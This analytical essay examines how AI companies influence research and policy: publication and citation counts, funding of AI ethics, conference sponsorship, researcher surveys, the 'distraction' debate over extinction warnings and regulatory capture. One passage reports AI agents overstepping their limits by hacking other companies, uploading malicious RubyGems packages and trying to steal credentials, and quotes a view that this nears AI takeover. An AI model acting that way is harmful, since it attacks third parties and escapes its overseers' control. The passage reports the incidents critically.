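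Industrial distraction would produce this pattern. Access to data doesn't explain it well, since an experimenter can show people false headlines without a platform's help. But the groups were small, at 31 to 82 papers each. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also say they can't tell whether company ties changed anyone's research or companies preferred people who already worked on these topics.

The best-supported 10 percent of authors also accounted for 79 percent of company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a company tie. About a third of the papers with academic editors had an editor with such ties, and none of the published papers disclosed this. A scholar without any ties may therefore need the approval of colleagues who have them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose weaker connections of their own, including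 Microsoft's support for a research centre to which two of them belong.

### What companies and universities publish about AI

For AI itself, the most useful count comes from Strauss and colleagues, who also proposed the legal protection for outside researchers. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They then used a keyword search and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability". This category includes alignment, bias, privacy and policy, so it covers much of AI ethics as well as AI safety.

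Companies devoted a somewhat larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did. Strauss and colleagues list 383 company papers and 795 university papers on these subjects, alongside 2,157 and 6,104 under the heading "All Generative AI". The four numbers add up to exactly 9,439, so the second pair must leave out the safety papers despite its heading. Adding them back gives these shares:

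- Companies: 383 out of 2,540, or 15.1 percent.
- Universities: 795 out of 6,899, or 11.5 percent.

Many papers have authors from several institutions. If each institution gets credit only for its share of the authors, the figures become 16.7 and 12.2 percent. Universities still wrote more of these papers in total, the equivalent of 438 to the companies' 255.

Company employment therefore doesn't seem to stop people from publishing on safety, but it may affect which problems they choose. Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before release. Companies consistently published little on policy or on what happens after release, and their attention to bias declined. Strauss and colleagues even say that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias. That may be true of published papers, but companies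 also do fairness work that they don't necessarily publish. Deng and colleagues found in their review of industry practice that in-house fairness tests had become more regular since 2023.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks of deployed AI. The table gives the number of matching papers, adjusted for authorship, and their share of each group's total output.

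| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
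| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| All, as reported | 217 (6.1%) | 67 (4.4%) |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" these subjects, but the study's own figures show that universities neglect them nearly as much. If companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 93 such papers, 26 more than they did. Medicine and misinformation account for that whole difference. The two groups published at about the same rate on persuasion, disclosure and copyright, and companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate.

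Commercial incentives could explain some of this, since invented facts annoy a chatbot's customers while misinformation mostly harms other people. Medicine is different because, unlike frontier companies, some universities have hospitals. The search terms included "hospital" and "clinician", which would also match papers about using AI to help doctors. Only 26 percent of the medical papers and 18 percent of the finance papers counted as safety and reliability research. So part of the gap may exist because universities do more medical research, whatever their attitude to risk.

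Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and the belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A researcher who fears catastrophe may choose to work on alignment whoever employs her, and Strauss and colleagues think the same belief influenced academic centres at Berkeley and Stanford. If so, a count by employer would underestimate the effect of this belief, because it would influence both company and academic researchers.

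A count of papers also can't distinguish a topic that a company ignores from one that it studies in secret. The number of published papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that DeepMind may have been publishing less on purpose, for competitive reasons, and also point to its change from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Google's Gemini models. But output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington, so corporate secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole decline. By March 2025, when the data end, the companies had published hardly anything on the safety of AI agents. The data can't show how they responded to the following year's incidents with agents.

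### Whose papers other researchers cite

Companies can influence the agenda by writing papers that other researchers build on. Strauss and colleagues counted 119,845 citations to the companies' 1,527 papers, or about 78 each, and 78,858 citations to the universities' 3,578 papers, or about 22 each. The average company paper was thus cited roughly three and a half times as often as the average university paper.

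These averages combine companies with very different citation counts. Google DeepMind alone received 58 percent of the companies' citations. OpenAI averaged about 278 citations per paper and Microsoft only 32, just above the University of Washington's 30. A single paper can also change an average greatly. The database seems to be missing an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, which would have raised that company's average to about 470.

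Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by the authors' employers, while Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked at who funded the research. They searched for funders in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences up to 2022. The share with industry funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of all papers between 2018 and 2022.

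They report that 12 percent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with only other funding and 2 percent of papers with no funding. These percentages are misleading. They match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The industry-funded group had an h-index of 570, meaning that 570 of its 4,801 papers, or 12 percent, had at least 570 citations each. The other two groups had h-indexes of 893 and 380, so the number of citations a paper needed to count as "highly cited" was different for each group.

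Dividing the h-index by the number of papers also favours small groups. Suppose ten papers have 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 citation. Six of them have at least five citations, but only five have at least six, so the h-index is 5, or 50 percent of the number of papers. Adding a second set of ten papers with the same citation counts raises the h-index only to 7, or 35 percent of the new total. The industry-funded group was by far the smallest of the three, so this method exaggerates its lead.

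The medians are a fairer comparison. They were 86 citations for industry-funded papers, 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. The advantage is therefore real, but funding is a weak predictor of how often a particular paper is cited. Gnewuch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations and took this to mean that funding explains 13.3 percent of the variation. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, less than 2 percent.

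Their evidence on topics is weaker still. The ten fields that industry-funded papers cited most, mostly within computer science, received 77 percent of those papers' citations. The equivalent figure for unfunded papers was 72 percent. Industry-funded papers also cited one another slightly more often than other papers cited them, but this tendency was stronger in the other two groups. Neither result suggests that company money greatly changes what researchers study.

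Estimates of company involvement vary widely with the definition. *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, published by Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), cites a study by Birhane and colleagues that found corporate ties in nearly 80 percent of highly cited machine-learning papers from 2018 and 2019. Birhane and colleagues counted an author's employer as well as funding, whereas Gnewuch and colleagues counted only the funding that authors acknowledged and included every paper at their ten conferences, not just highly cited ones.

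*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) describes a study in which Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,000 machine-learning papers from 2015 to 2019 to test whether company researchers write less about the social effects of their work. They found no significant difference between company and academic papers in the use of words connected with social impact. However, academic papers mentioned fashionable technical subjects, such as reinforcement learning, about two years later than company papers did. Academics may have followed the companies' lead even without company funding, but companies' greater computing power may also have let them start earlier on problems that everyone wanted to solve. The papers all predate ChatGPT, so the finding about social impact may no longer hold.

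### The money behind AI ethics

AI ethics also has ties to technology companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared these companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's, and reported that 58 percent of faculty working on AI ethics had received money from large technology companies. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) made this finding sound stronger by citing it as evidence about "a large majority" of ethics faculty at top American computer science departments.

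The original figure comes from Abdalla and Abdalla, who listed tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and found 49 with at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015. They could establish the funding history of 33, of whom 19 (58 percent) had taken company money at some point. Because the funding history of the other 16 is unknown, the true share of the 49 could be anywhere from 39 to 71 percent.

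Of the 83 AI faculty whose funding was known, 48 (58 percent) had received company money, the same share as among ethics researchers. Companies seem to have funded AI research in general, without singling out its critics. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and student funding, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers had some connection with a large technology company, compared with 125 of 148 computer scientists overall.

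This information dates from 2020 and shows the number of academics whom companies could have influenced, but not the number they did influence. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that the companies intended to influence anyone, but they argue that scholars who need grants will adjust their proposals to suit their funders. They take the tobacco industry's research council as a warning. It paid for a good deal of sound science, most of it unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. We know why it chose this research only because lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release their files, and nobody has comparable files on technology companies' grants.

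#### A conference that depends on its subjects

The main academic conference in AI ethics is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which published the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in 2021. According to *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023), written for the organisers, sponsors gave $365,000 in 2022, nearly half the cost of the event. Companies provided 71 percent of this money and foundations the rest. DeepMind, Sony AI and Amazon each gave $75,000.

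That year the steering committee rejected Google and Meta as sponsors, but the conference took money from DeepMind, which shared a parent company with Google. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that votes like these would exclude only companies that had recently been in the news. They also noted that a quarter of the committee's 72 members had ties to companies that are often sponsors.

Barocas and Hildebrandt list a distorted research agenda among the risks of sponsorship, but they also make a good case for taking the money. Without it, the conference might have to charge more, which would keep out students and civil-society groups. If it relied on foundations, it would compete for funds with campaigners who have fewer alternatives. Many foundations are also funded by technology fortunes and hold shares in the same companies, so their money isn't always more independent. They compare company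 sponsorship to a tax on the businesses that contribute most to the problems under discussion.

FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* gives sponsors no say over papers or speakers and puts all their money into a general fund. DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft were among the sponsors in 2021, when FAccT published the paper that Google had tried to withdraw. Sponsorship therefore didn't prevent at least one prominent piece of criticism, but we can't infer from this case how many critical papers people decided not to write. Sponsors who pay $30,000 or more get a list of attendees who have agreed to share their contact details, which could help a company recruit them.

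Some participants in the FAccT conference think company influence is a serious problem. It was a major theme in *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed people who had written, reviewed or organised for the conference. One respondent wrote that "Some questions are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research." Only 60 of the 918 people invited responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so. Laufer and colleagues also read the conference's papers and found that mathematical work on fairness had displaced discussion of policy and governance. Company money could have encouraged this, but so could the preferences of computer scientists, who made up a large part of the field.

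#### An audit paid for by the company under audit

Young and colleagues give a more concrete example of how a company can limit the questions researchers ask. Pymetrics sold software that scored job applicants by comparing their answers on a set of tasks with those of an employer's successful staff. It paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit the software and gave them access to the source code. FAccT accepted the resulting paper in 2021. Four of the paper's eight authors, including the chief executive, worked for Pymetrics.

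The audit tested whether the software met the "four-fifths" standard in American employment guidelines. Under this standard, if 50 percent of men pass a selection test, at least 40 percent of women should pass. The researchers found that the software met the standard, and Pymetrics later advertised the product as "independently audited".

Young and colleagues doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed, though they have no direct evidence for this. The audit's researchers disclosed the funding and wrote that Pymetrics had not altered their methods or results. Even if that is true and the results are reliable, the company had set the scope. The researchers did not study whether resembling current staff is a good reason to hire someone, or whether the test is fair to applicants who don't fit the legal categories.

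But the Northeastern team couldn't have seen the code without the company's cooperation. Embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic now face the same trade-off.

#### Which conferences companies support

FAccT's dependence on companies is part of a long trend. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) counts 19,124 cases of a company sponsoring one of 168 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. The share of conferences with company sponsors rose from under 50 percent to over 70 percent in the second half of the 2000s. Sponsorship grew for most of the period, then declined moderately after 2020, possibly because the pandemic moved conferences online.

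Companies were selective about which fields they sponsored. Machine learning and computer vision gained many sponsors after 2015, and one vision conference had more than 100 in 2017. Theoretical computer science's sponsors became somewhat less varied. Wang did not measure whether the money changed the topics of papers. Sponsors may have chosen machine learning because it was already popular and they could find customers and recruits there.

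### Three explanations for the same pattern

Company money or employment could change what a researcher studies. Companies could also choose people who already study topics the companies like. Or company researchers could study different topics because they see different things in their jobs. All three may happen at once, and counting papers at one moment can't separate their effects.

An invented example shows why. Ten researchers study misinformation, and each writes one paper a year about either the people who share false posts or the algorithm that recommends those posts. A company gives grants to five of them. The table describes two possible outcomes.

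| | The company selects | The company persuades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topics before the grants | 5 on users, 5 on the algorithm | 3 on users, 7 on the algorithm |
| Who receives grants | 4 who study users, 1 who studies the algorithm | 2 who study users, 3 who study the algorithm |
| Who changes topic | Nobody | 2 grant holders switch to users |
| Funded papers afterwards | 4 on users, 1 on the algorithm | 4 on users, 1 on the algorithm |
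| Unfunded papers afterwards | 1 on users, 4 on the algorithm | 1 on users, 4 on the algorithm |

Someone who looked only at the papers published afterwards could not tell the two cases apart. Bak-Coleman and colleagues are in roughly this position with their 295 papers.

Selection would still affect the agenda. Suppose the grants allow each funded researcher in the first case to write two papers a year. The field would then produce nine papers on users and six on the algorithm, so the share on users would rise from 50 to 60 percent without anyone changing topic. A company can therefore change what a field studies even if every scientist it funds is right to say that the money did not affect their choice of topic.

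Färber and Tampakis cite research by Jurowetzki and colleagues, who found that academics in AI were more likely to move to industry if they worked on deep learning or had more influential publications. Part of the companies' lead in citations may therefore come from hiring people whose work was already popular. People who already fear catastrophe may also seek out a company such as Anthropic because it employs others who agree with them.

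The best evidence that employment changes what researchers study comes from Google, where staff had to consult lawyers and public relations staff before studying sensitive topics. There is no comparable evidence of a company's grant changing an AI researcher's topic, but if a researcher dropped an idea before applying, there would be no record of it.

Company researchers' access to models and data explains some of the pattern in Strauss and colleagues' data. Employees can test models before release, so they have good reason to write about alignment and evaluation. But if access were the main cause, companies should also lead research on the effects of chatbots after release, because only they have the full records. Yet in just over five years, the five companies published the equivalent of only six papers on persuasion and similar behaviour and eight on misinformation. Either they mostly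 didn't study these subjects or they didn't publish the results, and fear of lawsuits would be a reason for both.

#### Data that could tell them apart

To find out whether company money changes what researchers study, someone would have to follow the same people over time. A good study would compare applicants who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar beforehand, so if the winners moved towards the company's preferred topics and the others didn't, the grant would be the likely cause. The full list of applicants would also show whether the company had passed over people who studied its products' faults. Companies have these lists but have little reason to release them.

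Changes in access to data would help to test how much researchers' choice of topics depends on what they can see. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many academics used to study its platforms, and X ended affordable access to its data. If independent scholars then dropped topics that needed the data, their choices had depended more on access than on preference. The opposite experiment would be to give outsiders the same records as employees and let them choose their own questions. The embedded programmes of 2026 don't quite do this, because the assessors need the companies' agreement.

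None of this would reveal research that companies start and never publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals should require an independent ethics board to approve company studies of people, perhaps with a public register of studies so that outsiders could see how many are never published. Much AI safety research would need a separate register, because running a model through a set of test questions involves no human subjects.

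## Whether extinction warnings serve companies and crowd out present harms

Grants, jobs and sponsorship quietly influence research, and critics accuse AI companies of also influencing it by publicly warning that AI could kill everyone. The complaint goes back at least to 2023, when Nature published an editorial on AI doomsday talk. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its view that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

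People who make this complaint often combine three claims that each need different evidence: that company leaders don't believe their own warnings, that the warnings benefit the companies whether or not anyone believes them, and that the warnings take attention or money away from harms AI is already doing. The last is called the distraction argument.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
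| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders don't believe the warnings | Private statements that contradict the public ones | The same warnings from before they had anything to sell |
| The warnings benefit companies | Sales, investment or favourable laws that would not otherwise have come | Lost customers, lawsuits or strict laws |
| The warnings crowd out present harms | Less concern, money, coverage or time for present harms than there would have been | No such fall when warnings spread |

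Any of these could be true without the others. For example, an executive could profit from telling the truth about the danger, or lie about it without gaining anything.

### Do company leaders believe what they say?

Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to AI safety, wrote an essay on 15 October 2026 against the view that the warnings are a corporate plot. In the three versions he describes, the companies want to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get regulation that leaves AI to a few well-connected firms. He calls all three "clearly false", arguing that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, that leaders such as Dario Amodei gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the plots would be "incredibly dumb".

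The evidence about Amodei is the most persuasive. He discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry, and a 62-page record of the discussion survives. He could not have been promoting a share sale that was thirteen years away.

But this is evidence about one man, and his arguments with Greg Brockman at OpenAI suggest that leaders of the same company can differ in how much they worry. People can also keep an old belief partly because it has become convenient.

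Some outside experts, such as Bengio, have come to believe that AI poses an extinction risk without having a company to promote. We therefore don't need a plot to explain why executives believe it too, although the experts' agreement doesn't prove what any executive thinks. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Dismissing views because of financial motives would also discredit some of the optimists, such as Yann LeCun, whose own AI company is worth $3 billion.

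Extinction warnings could backfire on a company that used them as a ploy, but the risk depends on the warning. Telling customers that a product might kill them is an odd way to sell it, and it invites lawsuits and strict laws. Even so, a cynical executive could have signed the 2023 extinction statement at little risk. An executive who calls for a slowdown, as Amodei did in September 2026, has more to lose if governments impose one.

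Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, also thinks the fear is real. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprints. He added that many executives choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he hears the same people express fear. If he is right, the public warnings understate what leaders believe. But Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*, notes that Coxon seems to have spent only a few months at Anthropic. Shultz wants harder evidence of what Coxon saw there.

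Together, this evidence makes it likely that at least some leaders, including Amodei, mean what they say, but it doesn't refute the claim that they benefit from saying it. A locksmith might honestly believe that cheap locks are dangerous and persuade the town to require a licence that only he can afford. His rivals would close and he would get rich. His sincerity wouldn't make the licence a good idea, and might have made him more persuasive.

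### What AI researchers worry about

Alexander's claim about outside experts rests largely on a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, with data from 2024. They questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Seventy-two percent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

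The same team's previous survey gives a better idea of who answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 researchers took part in 2023, or 15 percent of those with a working email address. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Academics and industry researchers both had a median of 5 percent, so working in industry didn't seem to make people more worried. This supports Alexander, although "industry" covers far more than the frontier companies. Abdalla and Abdalla found that many academics also have company funding, so the academic half of the comparison isn't wholly independent.

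The survey's 15 percent response rate leaves room for bias. Industry researchers were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but this probably matters little because they and the other respondents gave the same median answer. A bigger problem is that people who find the subject silly may have refused to take part. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, defends its method in an *FAQ* that mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10 percent of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions.

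Suppose 8.5 percent of everyone invited to the AI Impacts survey refused to take part and would all have put the risk at zero. If the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which AI Impacts says is still 5 percent. Such refusals would have to be much more common to change the median.

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, paid for the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts says it has little reason to please its funders because money for this kind of work is easy to find. That is less reassuring if most of the money comes from people with similar views.

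The exact percentages deserve little weight. In 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance ranged from 38 to 51 percent across four versions of the question. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how researchers asked.

Researchers who take extinction seriously don't necessarily consider it their top concern. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six percent said false information, such as deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 71 percent said the same of worsening inequality. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked lower, just below biased systems that make injustice worse.

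Calling for more safety research doesn't mean opposing AI ethics either. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues defined safety research as any AI research aimed mainly at minimising risks, which would include much of AI ethics. Half the respondents saw an extra example about reducing bias, which made no significant difference to the answers.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey and reported the complaint that speculation about the future distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. A University College London (UCL) survey, published in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to support the critics. The UCL team asked researchers an open question and sorted the answers by hand, as Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

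| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | "What worries you most about AI?" |
| Answers | 2,778 people in all, divided among versions of the question | 3,718 |
| Response rate | 15% | 4%, according to AI Impacts |
| Result | Median of 5% or 10% | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Academia and industry | Same median | Roughly the same share |

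The two results are compatible. A homeowner can think her house has a 10 percent chance of burning down one day and still worry most about the mortgage. Open questions also produce low figures for nearly everything. Malicious use was the most common worry, and it came up in 10.6 percent of answers. Bias, a central subject in AI ethics, came up in only 4.5 percent.

The UCL figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam counted worries about alignment and control (4.0 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent) separately from existential risk. Together, the three categories come to at most 8.4 percent, close to misinformation's 8.8 percent. Karanam is right that extinction doesn't preoccupy most AI researchers, though many of them do consider it a real possibility, as Alexander says.

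Where people work seems to affect their views more on questions where a company's interests are obvious. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which 25 percent of people in the AI industry would let companies train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20 percent of the British public. Academics were even more likely than the public to say that companies should need the creator's explicit permission.

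Researchers may also have become more worried since these surveys. In 2023, 35 percent of respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic, while 39 percent preferred faster progress. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so the real change could be smaller than it looks.

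Experts in AI aren't necessarily experts in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9 percent chance of extinction, compared with 5 percent among those who had thought little about them. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may read more about it.

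### Who gains from warnings, and who gains from denial

Extinction warnings might attract investment by making AI sound powerful. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes this charge, quoting earlier work by one of its authors, who wrote that talk of existential risk intensifies "capital investments into the digital economy". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, gives a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted investment in generative AI, and the faster development that followed made people more worried. This fits the order of events, since Microsoft and others were racing to launch chatbots before the pause letter appeared.

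Anthropic raised a record sum from investors in November 2026 while warning about its own technology. The warnings didn't frighten investors away, but that isn't evidence that they attracted any. Warnings are more likely to help with hiring, as a reputation for safety does. They could also lead to regulatory capture, for example through rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Writers on the left have produced some of the harshest criticism of the warnings, but also one of the sharpest attacks on people who deny the danger. In his September essay for *The Nation*, Futrelle lists the incidents that followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic revealed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta revealed that its agents had hacked one. OpenAI's agents had also attacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a code repository used across the software industry.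 The researchers who discovered the RubyGems attack said the agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI insisted that the agents' actions were "benign".

Dismissing these reports as hype supports OpenAI's side of that argument, because if the agents are just unreliable software with good publicity, the aggressive regulation Futrelle wants is unnecessary and the companies can carry on as before. Futrelle quotes Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in and felt it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She doubted that the next warning would be so clear, partly because companies "could paper over these problems".

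Companies can gain from both alarm and reassurance because the two usually concern different things. Warning about a future model makes a company look responsible and does it little harm. Admitting that this year's agents attacked a named business can bring lawsuits and investigations. A self-interested company would therefore raise alarm about the future while offering reassurance about its own recent incidents, and critics who concentrate on debunking the alarm may miss the reassurance.

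### Do stories about extinction reduce concern about present harms?

The best test of the distraction argument so far is a set of three experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists, at the University of Zurich, recruited 10,800 people online between February and June 2024. All were American except 1,500 British participants in the second experiment.

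Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts, about either existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

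The extinction stories made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the distraction argument were right, the stories should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows their effects on those ratings, with p-values in brackets. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

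| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Five of the six changes are increases. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. It deserves attention because perceived impact should fall if the distraction argument is right. But the fall didn't reappear in the third experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran with 4,800 people, partly to check earlier results.

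The third experiment's result wasn't significant, but it still makes a fall in perceived impact as large as 0.42 unlikely. The measured change was +0.11, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way. The true effect was therefore probably between −0.18 and +0.40. However, half of the people in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American. If extinction stories distract British readers but not American ones, the third experiment couldn't have shown it.

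*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in taking these experiments as proof that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Participants read five short texts once, while the critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants could also give every danger a nine, so they didn't have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reads the experiments more carefully, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

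Warning about extinction may not even be a good way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mostly for campaigning and policy organisations, tested messages about AI and found that those about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more readily. They argue that talk of extinction hasn't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Their paper came out ten months before Coxon's posts, one of which had 24.1 million views when Zeteo reprinted it. Extinction can evidently get people's attention, but the view count doesn't show that it leads to lasting action.

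### Newsrooms, lawmakers and grants

Extinction warnings could crowd out present harms in institutions even if they didn't make any reader worry less about those harms. A person can worry about both, but a newspaper has one front page, a parliamentary committee has a limited number of meetings and a funder has a limited budget.

Critics say that talk of existential risk has effects, such as more hype or a bigger role for technology executives, that distract from dealing with present harms. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, they need to show that the effect exists, that the talk caused it, and that it reduces work on present harms. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could cause such a distraction.

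It also finds that companies don't behave as if they were using extinction warnings to draw attention away from present harms. They show strong public concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, though these are only some of the present harms. OpenAI's agreements with its staff also seem to have restricted talk about all kinds of harm.

Evidence about newsrooms is mostly anecdotal. Shultz complained in September 2026 that other AI news had "swallowed up" two important reports, one in The Intercept about the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies and one in The American Prospect about Anthropic monitoring activists who oppose rapid AI development. One of the stories that overshadowed them was Coxon's resignation, but the other, about AI's apparent part in solving a famous mathematical problem, had nothing to do with extinction. The example shows that AI stories compete with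 one another, but not that extinction is the main competitor.

Counting stories would be better, but the count should be of the number of stories about present harms rather than their share of coverage. Suppose a newspaper publishes ten AI stories a week, eight of them about present harms. After a warning about extinction, it publishes sixteen, eight about extinction and eight about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 80 to 50 percent, but the number is unchanged. If the newspaper had still published only ten stories, five about extinction and five about present harms, it would have lost three stories about present harms.

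Lawmakers have limited time, and at the two-day Bletchley Park summit, discussion of frontier AI left little of it for discriminatory hiring software. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee also said that nobody could rule out catastrophe. It listed cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation as near-term risks. These overlap with AI safety as much as with AI ethics, so putting immediate harms first wouldn't necessarily mean adopting Gebru's agenda.

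Publications are the closest thing to a record of research priorities. Strauss and colleagues found that company research concentrated more on alignment and testing up to 2025, while its attention to bias declined. This is consistent with extinction warnings crowding out work on present harms, but companies also have a commercial reason to prefer alignment. Roytburg and Miller found that slightly more papers at academic conferences between 2020 and 2025 used only ethics keywords than used only safety keywords. Ethics research had clearly not disappeared, but a six-year total can't show whether it would have grown faster without the warnings.

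Whether grants for AI safety reduce the money for AI ethics depends on where the grants come from. If Open Philanthropy hadn't supported the Center for AI Safety, it would probably have spent the money on another global risk, such as pandemics, rather than on DAIR. LawZero's money from Canada and Germany is public, though, and could have paid for research on present harms. To know whether it displaced any, we would need to see what else the two governments had considered funding.

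## Who is heard when governments write rules

Governments write the rules that AI companies must follow, and the companies try to influence what those rules cover. Gebru calls this regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues write in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that some businesses, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also use the phrase when it suits their interests. Because both Gebru and venture capitalists can make the accusation, it needs a clear test.

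### Two conditions for capture

Wei and colleagues count a policy outcome as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers.

Suppose a company's lobbyists persuade a legislature to exempt older AI models from a safety test, and criminals then use one of those models to attack hospitals. This is capture because the lobbying produced an exemption that harmed the public.

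A real case, as one expert described it to Wei and colleagues, does not meet the second condition. Facebook's platform let advertisers target housing adverts by race. The expert said officials can take ten years to enforce old rules against technology companies because they don't understand what is happening and lack the capacity to act. The public suffered, but in this account nobody persuaded officials not to act. Limits on lobbying would therefore not have helped, though better training for officials might have solved the problem.

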